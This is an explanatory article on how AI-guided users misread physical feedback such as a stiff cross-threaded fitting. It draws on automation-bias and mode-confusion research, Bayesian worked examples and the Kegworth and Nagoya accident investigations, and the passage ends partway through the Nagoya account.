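# Misread Physical Feedback in AI-Guided Tasks

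## What it means to misread feedback during guided work

A person misreads physical feedback in guided manual work when the material or tool gives a sign that something has gone wrong and they take it as a sign that all is well. The error is older than computers, and a printed manual or a foreman can lead an apprentice into it just as easily as an AI assistant can. Many people now repair, assemble, cook and do laboratory work with step-by-step guidance from an AI assistant that has no access to what their hands feel.

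Suppose someone is replacing a threaded pipe fitting under a sink with help from a chat assistant. The assistant tells them to screw the fitting in clockwise and that it will feel stiff. The fitting goes in at a slight angle, and it feels stiff because its threads are cutting across the pipe's threads instead of following them. The user expected stiffness, so they reach for a longer wrench. Each further turn damages the threads more and makes the joint stiffer, so the work feels more and more like the assistant's description.

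"Stiff" can describe both a good pipe joint and a cross-threaded one. The assistant's remark is understandable, because many pipe threads taper and a good joint does tighten as it goes in. But a fitting that starts straight usually turns easily by hand at first and stiffens later, while a cross-threaded one tends to bind almost at once.

### Wrong advice, a sign and a misreading

A user misreads physical feedback in this sense only when the AI's advice is wrong or does not fit the task at hand, the material shows signs of the problem, and the user takes those signs as confirmation that the advice is right.

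Advice can be plainly false about the object. *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026) studied people with visual impairments who made their own assistive devices with an AI assistant. The assistant sometimes described features of the building kit that did not exist. Three participants could not work out why their solutions failed. The remark about the pipe fitting, by contrast, is true of pipe fittings in general but misleading about this one. Such advice is harder to catch because a user who checks a manual will find the same thing there.

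The material also does not always show that something is wrong. Caetano, Aponte and Sra (2024), in *An Interaction Design Toolkit for Physical Task Guidance*, describe a university course whose students acted out coffee-making with a simulated AI guide. In one failure, the guide did not detect that salt had been used in place of sugar. Salt and sugar pour in much the same way, so there is very little feedback to misread until somebody tastes the coffee.

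Two other failures can look much like misread feedback to an observer. A user may not notice the stiffness in the joint because she is reading the next step on her phone while she turns. Or she may notice it and suspect a crossed thread, but carry on because the water has been off since morning. A sharper signal would help the inattentive user, but the impatient user already suspects the problem and needs a better reason to stop. If a user takes the stiffness as a sign that the joint is tightening correctly, a sharper signal may do harm, because the stiffer the joint gets, the better it matches what the assistant led her to expect.

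### The basic terms

**Physical feedback** is what the user gets from the material or the tool through touch, sound, sight or smell, such as the click of a memory module going into its slot, the gap under a lid or the heat of a motor housing. Much of it is ambiguous even before the user's expectations affect how they interpret it. In an experiment described in *Haptics of Screwing and Unscrewing for its Application in Smart Factories* (2018), a robot drove a screw into plastic while instruments recorded the turning force, or torque. The torque rose rapidly when the head of the screw reached the surface, which in this case meant that the screw was fully in. The program had no torque limit, so the robot kept turning and ruined the thread.

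The robot in *Autonomous Industrial Assembly using Force, Torque, and RGB-D sensing* (2020) threaded a nut onto a stud and stopped once the torque reached a set limit. The programmers had in effect supplied an **advance description**, a statement before the step of what the user will feel or see. Their description, that high torque means the step is done, was reasonable, but friction between the robot's fingers and the base plate was occasionally enough to reach the limit, whatever the state of the nut.

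A **disconfirming signal** is physical feedback that is more likely if the advice or its execution is wrong than if all is well. The strength of the feedback is not part of the definition. A loud crack is not a disconfirming signal if it occurs just as often in good assemblies as in bad ones. A faint wobble may be decisive if it hardly ever occurs in a good assembly.

**Mode confusion** means acting on the belief that a system is in one state when it is in another, and so misreading its responses. For example, a user may not notice that a power drill is set to reverse. When the screw will not bite, he concludes that the wood is hard and leans on the drill. The research literature uses the related term mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats it as a breakdown of person and machine together, which requires both a user who has lost track of the current setting and a machine in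 which the same input has different effects in different settings.

**Situation awareness** is a broader idea, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. A cook making custard perceives small grains in the pan, understands that the egg is beginning to set, and projects that another minute on the heat will curdle it. Misread feedback is a failure of understanding that can occur even when perception is accurate. The user under the sink feels the resistance accurately and could probably describe it well, but she misunderstands what it means, so she expects a tight joint where a plumber would expect a leak.

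**Automation bias** is relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. For example, someone repairing a laptop sends the assistant a photo of a screw, is told it is the right one, and drives it in without comparing it with the screw he took out. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe the bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. Researchers divide the resulting errors into omissions, where the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commissions, where the person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and beginners make these errors when an aid is imperfect, and training or instructions cannot prevent the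 bias.

The pipe fitting case is closest to an error of commission, but it does not fit the category well. In the standard case, a person follows the aid's instruction despite a contrary indication. The user under the sink would report no conflict. She checked the joint, and as far as she could tell, its condition was consistent with what the assistant had told her. General advice to check the assistant against reality might therefore not have helped her, since she could fairly say she had done so.

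### From the cockpit to the workbench

Much of the thinking about mode confusion comes from research on airliner cockpits. An autopilot has many modes, and some change without the pilot doing anything, for instance when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. In one design, the pilot uses the same display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, and the two entries look almost alike although they command quite different descents. A pilot who has the wrong mode in mind can look at the instruments and see nothing wrong.

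Hands-on work has the same structure. Turning a fitting clockwise seats the thread if it is straight and destroys it if it is crossed, and the person cannot directly see which it is. In the cockpit, the hidden state is the autopilot's mode. The autopilot is always in a definite mode, so its designers can display that mode, make the display clearer or cut the number of modes. Under the sink, the hidden state is a property of the workpiece, the angle at which the threads met. Better display design cannot help there because no instrument has measured that angle.

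The assistant's picture of the job is another hidden state at the workbench. It consists of the assumptions about the part, the tool and the current step from which the assistant generates its next message, and it can be wrong even when every message is fluent. Caetano and his co-authors warn that an AI system's understanding of the physical world may not match the user's embodied knowledge, gained by handling objects, and that this mismatch can lead to incorrect instructions. They build on the psychologist Don Norman's "gulf of evaluation", the gap between what a person can perceive of a system and the system's actual state, and apply such gulfs to the AI as well as the user. Both have to interpret the physical surroundings, so both can misjudge the same joint. If the user's only idea of a good joint comes from the assistant, the two misjudgements are not independent.

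Two further differences between cockpit and workbench have opposite effects on how easily a person catches an error. An autopilot in the wrong mode may have no visible effect for a long time, whereas a crossed thread resists at once, which ought to make the error easier to catch. But airline pilots train on their aircraft and know how a normal approach looks, while someone who changes a pipe fitting once in ten years doesn't remember how a good one feels. She may have only the assistant's single sentence to judge the resistance by.

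### What each kind of assistant can sense

A text chat assistant receives only what the user types and any photographs the user sends, so it learns what the hand feels only if the user decides to describe it. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of assistants that work from a first-person camera view, notes that when an assistant waits for questions, people may never ask because they are unaware that something is wrong. The problem is especially serious when users misread physical feedback, because someone who takes stiffness as a sign that the work is going correctly sees nothing to report.

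Photographs are of limited help. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) followed blind users through assembly, operation and troubleshooting with AI-rewritten manuals. Participants sent pictures with specific questions, such as whether a part was the manual override switch, and the answers often did not address the question. The tools also often left out tactile and orientation cues, which these users especially needed. Requests for clarification took up 20 to 30 per cent of the time on a task and seldom improved the guidance. The figures do not apply directly to sighted users, who can fill some of these gaps by looking. But without tactile cues, sighted users are just as uninformed about how a thread should feel.

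A voice assistant leaves the user's hands free, and its microphone may pick up the sounds of the work as well as speech. Some versions add a motion sensor. *Human-AI collaboration in physical tasks* (Arakawa, 2025) describes PrISM, a research assistant that runs on a smartwatch and infers the current step of a task from wrist movement and sound. Its accuracy is about 50 to 60 per cent, and one of its test tasks is a latte recipe of 19 steps. Because the guess is often wrong, the assistant states it before answering, for example by saying that if you are washing your hands, the next step is cutting vegetables. The user can then hear which step the assistant has assumed and correct it. This reveals part of the assistant's otherwise hidden model of the job, but not the state of the workpiece, since a wrist could stop turning because the joint is finished, the thread is crossed or the user is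 resting.

A camera in a phone on a stand or in a pair of smart glasses can in principle pick up a fitting that sits at an angle. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve products released between September 2023 and June 2026. The cameras with a published resolution range from 8 to 16 megapixels, and nearly all the products have motion stabilization. All twelve have microphones. Only three are listed as having spatial awareness, the ability to map the surroundings in three dimensions. The comparison includes no sensor for force at the wearer's hand, and the touch control on all twelve is for operating the glasses. The paper also lists hands among the obstacles to following an object from the wearer's viewpoint, because they cover what they hold. When the wearer tightens a fitting, a hand and a wrench cover the part the camera needs to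 see.

Even with a clear view, an assistant may fail to correct a mistake. *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of assistants that watch and listen in real time, includes a session in which the user asks the model to watch a toy excavator being assembled and correct mistakes in time. About 22 seconds in, the arm goes on backwards. The model, DuplexOmni, had commented on the initial alignment within the first second, and it produced no further output. One session is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates a hazard specific to assistants that watch, since a user who has asked for corrections and hears none has good reason to take the silence as approval.

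Sound might fill part of the gap, since slipping tools and cracking plastic are audible. But Li and colleagues found that the error-detection methods they reviewed used only video, text and gaze direction.

Augmented-reality assistants draw instructions onto the user's view of the real object, such as an arrow around a fitting that shows which way to turn it, but their sensing is mostly that of a camera headset. An arrow on a fitting may well give the impression that the system has examined that fitting, which a line of text in a chat window does not. Designers can share that impression, as the student prototypes in Caetano and colleagues' course show. Prototypes meant for teaching a skill gave users fewer chances to correct the AI than those meant for completing a task, and presumed that the AI's knowledge was superior. These were mock-ups, many of them cardboard, by eight teams of newcomers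 to the field, so they are evidence of what designers assume, not of how products behave. Many wearable assistants cannot draw arrows. Six of the twelve products in Yuan and colleagues' comparison have no display, and neither do the first glasses for Google's Android XR system, which Rutherford (2026) tried in November for *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

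Counting damaged fittings does not show how many were damaged because the user misread the feedback. Inattention, impatience and mistaking stiffness for success can all result in the same stripped thread. Telling these causes apart requires a record of what the user thought the resistance meant, and few studies of hands-on work have collected one.

Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct how a person misread physical feedback from recordings and interviews, but they see only the cases that ended badly, and the automation involved was rarely anything like a chat assistant. Experimenters can plant a faulty instruction in a simulator and observe who follows it, but the contrary evidence usually appears on a screen, and participants may weigh it differently from a force against the palm. Reports from users of current products come from the right setting but can't be used to calculate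 an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar jobs went well. Tests of the assistants measure how often the advice is wrong but don't include the users who might act on it. Inferring what people do with a wrench in hand from what they do with screens is the least secure step, and it still rests mostly on analogy.

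## How an instruction changes what a signal means

A novice who feels resistance in a fitting must rely mostly on the assistant's words to judge whether a good joint would feel that way. Those words can mislead her in three ways.

### Three routes

An assistant can change how a user interprets a signal by describing it in advance. Suppose the assistant says that a fitting will feel stiff, and the user isn't sure how a sound joint should feel. She then takes stiffness to be normal, so the resistance she feels no longer suggests a fault to her. The description has impaired her understanding, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

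**Assumed completion** is an instruction that takes for granted that the previous step succeeded. "Now that the fitting is seated, turn the water back on" sends the user to the valve without describing how anything should feel, and she may never look back at a fitting that sits visibly crooked on the pipe. The harm is mostly at the first level, perception, because she doesn't look for the sign. But the false assumption also affects how she interprets whatever she notices later. If she sees a drip, for example, she may conclude that it is coming from somewhere else because she believes the fitting is seated.

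**Reassurance** is when the user reports something odd and the assistant replies that it is normal. By then the user has noticed the stiffness and begun to question it. The reply again damages understanding, this time by leading her to drop a question she had raised herself. It can also damage the third level, projection, because "keep going and it will seat" is a forecast. Reassurance probably does more harm per occasion than the other two, since it comes when the user is closest to stopping.

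### The arithmetic of a stiff joint

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put rough figures on this. In odds form, the rule is:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The **likelihood ratio** of a signal is how many times more probable the signal is if something is wrong than if all is well. A signal with a ratio of 1 gives no information about whether something is wrong.

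Suppose that one fitting in ten has crossed threads, so the odds of crossed threads are 1 to 9. Suppose also that the probability of stiffness in the first turn is 0.9 if the threads are crossed and 0.1 if the joint is sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives even odds, so a user who feels stiffness in the first turn should raise her belief that the threads are crossed from 10% to 50%.

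Suppose the assistant tells her the fitting will feel stiff, so she puts the probability of stiffness on a sound thread at 0.8. The pipe is unchanged, but the ratio drops to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the same stiffness raises her belief only from 10% to 11%. Further stiff turns widen the gap between her belief with the instruction and without it, if each counts as independent evidence.

| Stiff turns so far | Belief in a crossed thread, no description | Belief after "it will feel stiff" |
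|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 11% |
| 2 | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% |

The gap matters only if it changes what she does. Suppose unscrewing the fitting to inspect the threads takes 10 minutes and a stripped thread delays her by 50. Checking is then worthwhile if the probability of a crossed thread is above 10/50, or 20%. One stiff turn takes her past that threshold without the description, but with it she is still below the threshold after three. She would need seven, and by then the thread may already be stripped.

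The same threshold shows how strong an advance description has to be before it does harm. For one stiff turn to raise her belief in a crossed thread above 20%, the user needs a likelihood ratio above 2.25, so she must put the probability of stiffness on a sound thread below 0.4. A remark that sound joints are occasionally stiff might well keep her estimate below that. If she instead takes the assistant to mean that sound joints are practically always stiff, and puts the probability at 0.95, the ratio falls below 1. Stiffness then slightly lowers her belief in a crossed thread, and a fitting that turns easily raises it. Only in this case does she strictly take resistance as confirmation that the thread is sound. At 0.8, she treats it as almost no evidence either way.

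Assumed completion changes a different term in the formula, lowering the odds before the signal. If "now that the fitting is seated" cuts the user's starting belief from 10% to 2%, one stiff turn raises it to 16%, just short of the threshold, and a second raises it to 62%. This delays her by one turn, compared with six for the advance description. A user who still reads the evidence correctly can recover from a wrong starting belief fairly easily.

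When an assistant says that a stiff pipe fitting is normal, the user gains new evidence about whether the thread is crossed. The strength of that evidence depends on how much less likely the assistant is to say "that's normal" about a crossed thread than about a sound one. An assistant that knows only that the joint "feels stiff" would presumably say it in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a user who thought there was a 50% chance of a crossed thread should still think so. But if she wrongly assumes that the assistant would have caught 19 out of 20 crossed threads and would never question a sound one, her estimate drops to about 5%. The reply can be stronger evidence if she reports that the fitting was stiff from the first quarter turn, because anyone who knows pipes can use that detail to tell a crossed thread from a sound one.

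All these figures are illustrative, and the 0.8 is an assumption about how far one sentence moves a novice. In laboratory experiments with faulty aids, people do discount contrary signals, though mostly signals on screens. The three stiff turns aren't independent, because grit or old sealant would make all of them stiff in a sound joint, so 99% is too high. The model also has only two states, although the fitting might be the wrong size, and it treats each turn as either stiff or not, although a person can also feel how early the resistance begins. It assumes that the check never fails and that the damage happens all at once, when each turn does some of it. People don't multiply odds while fixing a sink, and the calculation gives the conclusion a careful reasoner would draw from the beliefs the assistant has given her. That is useful because it shows that a user can reason correctly and still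 strip the thread.

### Hidden states and late surprises

Computer scientists who study automation also describe this kind of failure without probabilities. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) represents the automated system and the operator's mental model of it as two state machines, each a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then runs both machines through every possible sequence of inputs and looks for mismatches between them, each of which is a potential mode confusion.

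In Rushby's example, a captain in a flight simulator set an MD-88 autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself into a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the setting that limited the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and left no limit on the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." The setting had armed and then disarmed, and the only sign was a change in the display. Rushby's program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds from a few simple rules, using a mental model in which an armed limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches the set altitude.

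The captain found out late, which is common with hidden states. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) illustrates the delay with a small machine that has four modes and a user whose mental model has only three. For one sequence of inputs, the machine's outputs match the user's expectations throughout. For another, the user's model stops matching the machine's state at the second input, but the outputs don't differ from what the user expects until the fourth, so the user is surprised two steps after the mismatch began.

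Someone who fits the side panel of a flat-pack bookcase back to front may find that the dowels go in, the shelves sit level and the screws bite. They discover the mistake only when the back panel has no groove to slide into. Each good fit was real physical feedback, but it would have occurred with the panel either way round, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence that the panel was on correctly. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, argue that, seen from outside, two states of a system differ only if the system may behave differently in the future. By that standard, the bookcase is in a different state as soon as the panel goes on backwards, even though the user can't yet feel any difference.

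Misreading a crossed thread is less excusable, because it can feel different from a correctly engaged one. A crossed thread binds in the first turn, while a correctly engaged one tightens in the last. Bredereke and Lankenau model the user's senses as a translation from events in the world to events in the mind, and warn that a translation that loses information is bound to cause mode confusion. The word "stiff" can lose information in the same way. Once the assistant has used it, both early binding and late tightening match what the user was waiting for.

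Bredereke and Lankenau define a user as surprised when the system does something her mental model rules out, or fails to do something it requires. A user who expects a good thread to turn easily at first is surprised by the first stiff turn. If the assistant has told her in advance to expect stiffness, she isn't surprised until the fitting leaks, even though the workpiece is the same. Bredereke and Lankenau design by the motto that "the user must not be surprised". This is a good aim for an autopilot, whose designers can change its behaviour to match what pilots expect. It is a bad aim for a pipe fitting if the assistant achieves it by getting the user to accept more as normal, because she needs the early surprise to stop before she ruins the thread.

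Their classification of causes also separates two of the three routes. An advance description of this kind gives the user incorrect knowledge of how the system behaves. Assumed completion doesn't change what she knows about the system's behavior but gives her the wrong starting state, much as when an operator misremembers the current mode. In the odds, a wrong starting point took one extra turn to correct, while a wrong rule took six.

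Designers can apply the formal approach to instructions as well as machines. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, whose work Bredereke and Lankenau survey, model the machine and the user separately, then search the combined model for states that indicate confusion. They also propose a formal check of whether the user receives all the information she needs. Rushby suggests writing out an instruction manual as a state machine and comparing it with the real system. A designer could check an assistant's advice the same way by listing, for each step, what the user will feel if the work is sound, what she will feel if it is not, and what the advice leads her to expect. If nothing contradicts her expectations until after the damage, the instruction is faulty, however attentive she is.

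Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that randomly flips the pilot's belief about the mode. The resulting confusions were harmless once a light showed the true setting and the pilot checked it before each action. A pipe has no such light, and the closest substitute is a **discriminating check**, a quick test whose result differs depending on whether the step is going right or wrong. One example is backing the fitting off and starting it again with the fingers, since a properly aligned thread should run freely for the first turns.

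These models don't estimate how likely any confusion is, and Rushby notes that his approach doesn't account for attention or the difficulty of recalling the right mental model. He examines a model that a pilot might plausibly hold, not one taken from a particular pilot. That is enough to find faulty designs, but psychology is needed to explain why a person who could run a check that distinguishes between the possibilities so often runs a useless one.

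### Testing for what one expects

People tend to test an idea by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) calls this the positive test strategy. The paper starts from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to find the rule. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" will try 6, 8, 10 and hear that it fits. The actual rule is "any increasing numbers", so no triple that increases by two can expose the mistake.

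Klayman and Ha disagree with the many psychologists who had taken such results as proof of a harmful bias towards confirmation. They show that positive testing is often the better way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong, provided the property is fairly rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as have the property. If one case in ten has the property, a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative one to find a counterexample. A doctor who wants to know whether some risk factors predict a rare disease will learn more from people who have those factors than from a random sample of those who don't.

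Positive testing fails when the result would be the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. In one line of experiments, people trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert tended to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers because both accept the question's premise. Klayman and Ha attribute the error to mistaking an uninformative question for an informative one, not to positive testing itself.

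The user under the sink makes the same error when she gives the fitting another turn to check whether it is stiffening as the assistant said it would. It will stiffen whether or not the thread is crossed. Klayman and Ha propose measuring a test by how far one can expect it to shift one's belief. On the figures used earlier, the first turn shifts an uninstructed user's belief that the thread is crossed by an average of 14.4 percentage points, counting shifts in both directions. After the assistant's advance description, she can expect an average shift of 1.8 points, one-eighth as much.

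Some of the reviewed research is more encouraging. When people can choose which questions to ask, they choose reasonably informative ones, though they still prefer questions to which a "yes" would support their idea. A novice plumber doesn't have that choice, because the assistant's instruction implies a single question. The party question may therefore be a fair guide to her situation, although personality interviews are quite different from plumbing.

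Her test is also part of the job, which pulls her in the same direction. When an action brings both information and reward, people tend to repeat what they think works. Klayman and Ha use an example from Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, in which a university admissions panel can check how the students it admitted turned out but rarely learns how the rejected ones would have done. To find out, it would have to admit applicants it expects to fail. Similarly, backing out a fitting might reveal a crossed thread, but if the joint is sound, she has undone her work for nothing.

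### Explaining oddities away

A user may keep the same view of the job even when a sign plainly does not fit it. The data/frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues set out in 2006, offers an explanation. A frame is the story, plan or picture a person uses to make sense of a situation, and it also determines what she counts as data. When something does not fit, she may question the frame, replace it, or preserve it by explaining the oddity away. Preserving the frame is often the right choice, because most real jobs involve oddities that mean nothing.

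A novice may assume from the assistant's advice that the joint is tightening, and interpret what she sees accordingly. She takes a curl of brass on the cabinet floor for dirt, and thinks the fitting may lean a little because the old pipe was never straight. In the Bayesian example, the assistant told the user beforehand how a sound joint behaves, whereas here she explains each oddity herself after noticing it. Because she dismisses each one separately, she never considers the two or three weak signs that together should have made her stop.

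When the assistant reassures her, she doesn't even have to come up with an explanation herself. The assistant's explanation may also be better than hers, since an assistant that knows a lot about plumbing can name many harmless reasons for a stiff joint. The theory supports this mechanism but doesn't show how common it is, because it gives no rate at which people keep a frame they should have dropped.

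Bredereke and Lankenau report Hourizi and Johnson's criticism that automation surprises in the cockpit are more than slips of perception, because pilots selectively notice what agrees with the mode they have in mind. If they are right, a clearer signal alone will not always help, because how the user already understands the situation affects what she does with the signal.

### Acting produces the evidence

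The user learned most of what she knows about the joint by turning it. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) builds a theory around this kind of learning. In this theory, people act, interpret the results and develop alternative explanations, and each of these affects the others.

The theory grew out of a study of 39 anaesthesia residents, which *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes in more detail. The residents faced a simulated patient whose blood oxygen was falling. Mucus was partly blocking the breathing tube, but an asthma attack or a collapsed lung also seemed plausible, and the residents needed treatment and tests to tell them apart. Eleven residents fixated on a wrong diagnosis. They considered their favourite diagnosis ten times on average, but tried only two different treatment steps for a diagnosis.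 Nine residents worked through more of the steps, 3.6 on average, and seven of them were the only residents to clear the airway.

In the computer model that Morrison and colleagues built from these observations, the more plausible a diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new cues, which makes the diagnosis seem more plausible still. The simulated doctor never leaves the first diagnosis when this loop is strong, but when it is very weak, she abandons even the correct one before the evidence for it has built up. Seventeen of the real residents did something similar, jumping from one diagnosis to the next. Some stubbornness is therefore useful. An assistant that taught users to give up on a step at every odd sensation would be little improvement, because they would never finish a repair.

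The comparison with pipework fails in one respect, which leaves the user worse off than the residents. In the model, every action taken on a wrong diagnosis produces evidence against it, and the fixated doctor gives that evidence too little weight. A user who has accepted the assistant's description may give her evidence the weight it seems to deserve, because she believes that a sound joint would feel much the same. The successful residents got closer to the truth by taking more steps, whereas she feels only more stiffness as she keeps turning the wrench.

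The model also leaves out the way the user's actions change the joint itself. Each turn of a cross-threaded fitting makes the joint stiffer, so it matches the assistant's description more closely. The user thus creates evidence for the false cause, whereas a fixated resident misinterprets evidence that still points to the true one.

### Trusting an adviser who is usually right

If the assistant is nearly always right, a novice who trusts her own unease over its advice will do worse on average. Trusting the assistant is then rational, so it may seem unfair to call any of this an error.

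Suppose ten of 100 pipe-fitting jobs have crossed threads. If the assistant's description is true of the first turn, 80% of sound joints are stiff at that point. A user who inspects every stiff joint makes 81 checks and misses one crossed thread, losing 860 minutes in all. A user who trusts the assistant and never checks strips ten threads and loses 500 minutes, which is six hours less. If the description is false of the first turn, only 10% of sound joints are stiff at that point. Inspecting every stiff joint then means 18 checks and one missed thread, for a total of 230 minutes. Never checking still loses 500 minutes, which is four and a half hours more. Trusting the assistant therefore saves time on average if its description is true in more than about 43% of such jobs, and an assistant that is right 95% of the time is well above that threshold.

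But 95% may be the wrong figure to use, because it describes the assistant's advice in general, and the user needs to know how reliable this remark is about the first turn of a thread. "It will feel stiff" is true of a tapered joint near the end and usually false at the beginning, so an assistant that is right 95% of the time overall could be wrong about the first turn nearly every time. The 95% may also be too high. If a cross-threaded joint holds for a month, the user remembers it as a success, and like the admissions panel, she never sees the cases that would show her the mistake.

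Feeling the signal won't correct her belief either. Suppose she begins 95% sure that the description holds for the first turn. Counting sound and crossed threads together, she should expect stiffness in 81 jobs out of 100 if the description holds and in 18 if it does not. Feeling stiffness therefore raises her confidence in the description to nearly 99%, which is the correct inference from what she believes. A crossed thread should lower her trust in the assistant, but the stiffness it produces raises her trust instead.

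It is reasonable to trust a usually correct adviser when the user would notice an error before the damage is done, through a sign that the advice has not already explained. A cook can trust an assistant's oven temperature because she will smell burning if it is much too high. If the assistant has also told her that the crust will smell a little burnt, she can no longer rely on the smell to warn her. The assistant's record on other recipes does not make up for this, because it is little evidence about this oven.

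A quick, reliable check makes the disagreement matter much less. The user should check when the probability of a crossed thread exceeds a threshold, which is the time the check takes divided by the time the damage would take to repair. If she can back the fitting off and restart it by hand in two minutes, and this reveals a crossed thread as reliably as a ten-minute inspection, the threshold falls from 20% to 4%. She should then check even if she accepts everything the assistant told her and puts the probability at 11%. If the assistant mentions the check together with the stiffness, she has a reason to check without trusting the assistant any less.

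## What accident investigations found

In each of the four accidents described here, trained people had an instrument or a simple test within reach that could have exposed their mistake. They saw no reason to check and carried on, because the signs they were paying attention to seemed to fit what they already believed. None of the accidents involved an AI assistant, but they are useful here because the records preserve much of what people saw, did and said while they were making the mistake.

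### Kegworth: the symptoms eased for another reason

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 with 126 people on board was climbing out of London towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. They throttled back the right engine, which was working normally, and the shuddering stopped within two seconds. They then shut the right engine down and headed for East Midlands Airport. About four kilometres from the runway, the left engine lost power. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment near the village of Kegworth, and 47 passengers died.

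Trimble (1990), the official investigator, wrote in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* that he could not establish why the pilots chose the right-hand engine. When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say "left" and then said "the right one". The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments. The captain recalled reasoning that the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, and that the right-hand engine supplied most of the cabin's air. That reasoning might have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air. Trimble doubted that this reasoning had much influence in the 19 seconds before the captain gave the order. He thought it more likely that the captain had accepted the first officer's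 answer.

The shuddering came from repeated stalls in the left engine's compressor, in which the flow of air through the blades breaks down and recovers. The damaged engine could no longer sustain the power set for the climb, and the autothrottle, which moves the throttles to hold a target fan speed, was still responding to each swing in the engine's speed. The pilots switched off the autothrottle just before they pulled back the right throttle. It happened to have just set the left throttle slightly lower, and the throttle stayed at that setting. With a steady and slightly smaller demand, the left engine recovered. By coincidence, its final recovery began at almost exactly the moment the right throttle closed.

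The smell misled them in a similar way. It came from fan blades rubbing against the soft seals around them, and the air conditioning carried it into the aircraft. The captain remembered the smell and smoke clearing as soon as the right engine was off, which finally convinced him he had been right. But he had already reduced power on the left engine for the descent, so the rubbing had probably eased by then.

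The pilots' inference was reasonable given what they knew. Suppose they had thought the two engines equally likely to be at fault. Suppose also that closing an engine's throttle stops the shuddering 19 times in 20 if that engine is faulty, but only once in 20 if it is sound. When the shuddering stopped, they should have become 95% sure that the right engine was to blame. In fact, switching off the autothrottle had made the shuddering likely to stop even if the left engine was faulty, so the change was almost no evidence of which engine had failed. Neither pilot had any reason to know this. Trimble wrote that only "an exceptional crew" would have questioned the link between their action and its welcome result.

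Other signs did distinguish the two engines. The left engine's vibration gauge stood at its maximum for about three minutes. Neither pilot noticed it, and they had not been trained to use it to diagnose faults. Such gauges had a poor reputation from older aircraft, and the new electronic pointer was small and close to a more prominent number in the same colour. Many passengers saw fire coming from the left engine and were puzzled to hear the captain announce trouble with the right one, but none of them spoke up. Trimble attributed their silence to an assumption that the pilot has full information about the aircraft. Someone who believes an assistant can see the job may well keep quiet for the same reason.

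The best test available was to throttle back each engine in turn. Trimble considered throttling back the right engine an entirely appropriate first step, provided the captain then tried the left. Instead, the pilots shut down the right engine, so they could no longer compare its readings with the left engine's and lost one way of discovering their mistake.

When the shuddering stopped, it affected the pilots much as an assistant's "that's normal" might, settling a question they might otherwise have pursued. But it was a real physical change, which usually deserves considerable weight as evidence, whereas an assistant's reassurance may deserve none. A closer parallel at home would be a washing machine that stops rattling because the drum has slowed down, just after its owner tightens a panel on an assistant's advice.

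### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode, the setting for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode. Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one of the pilots switched on the autopilots, perhaps for help getting back down to the approach path. Go-around mode was still on, so the autopilots tried to climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

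The wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilots could tilt the whole tailplane (the horizontal stabiliser), which has a much stronger effect for each degree of movement. Over about 18 seconds they tilted it almost as far nose-up as it would go, while the first officer pushed the elevators further nose-down. At first the two roughly cancelled out. When he also reduced power, the aircraft began to descend, so pushing briefly appeared to work. Then the nose rose despite the pilots' efforts. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

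The first officer must have felt an abnormally strong resistance in the wheel, according to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The flight recorder showed the elevators going from less than 3 degrees nose-down to 8.5 degrees as the stabiliser moved against him, so the load on his hands presumably grew. The voice recorder also picked up three sounds that were probably the trim switch. Pilots normally use that switch to take the load off the wheel, but on this aircraft it does nothing while an autopilot is engaged. If he was trying to do that, he had noticed the resistance but was treating it as a load to remove rather than as a sign that something was working against him.

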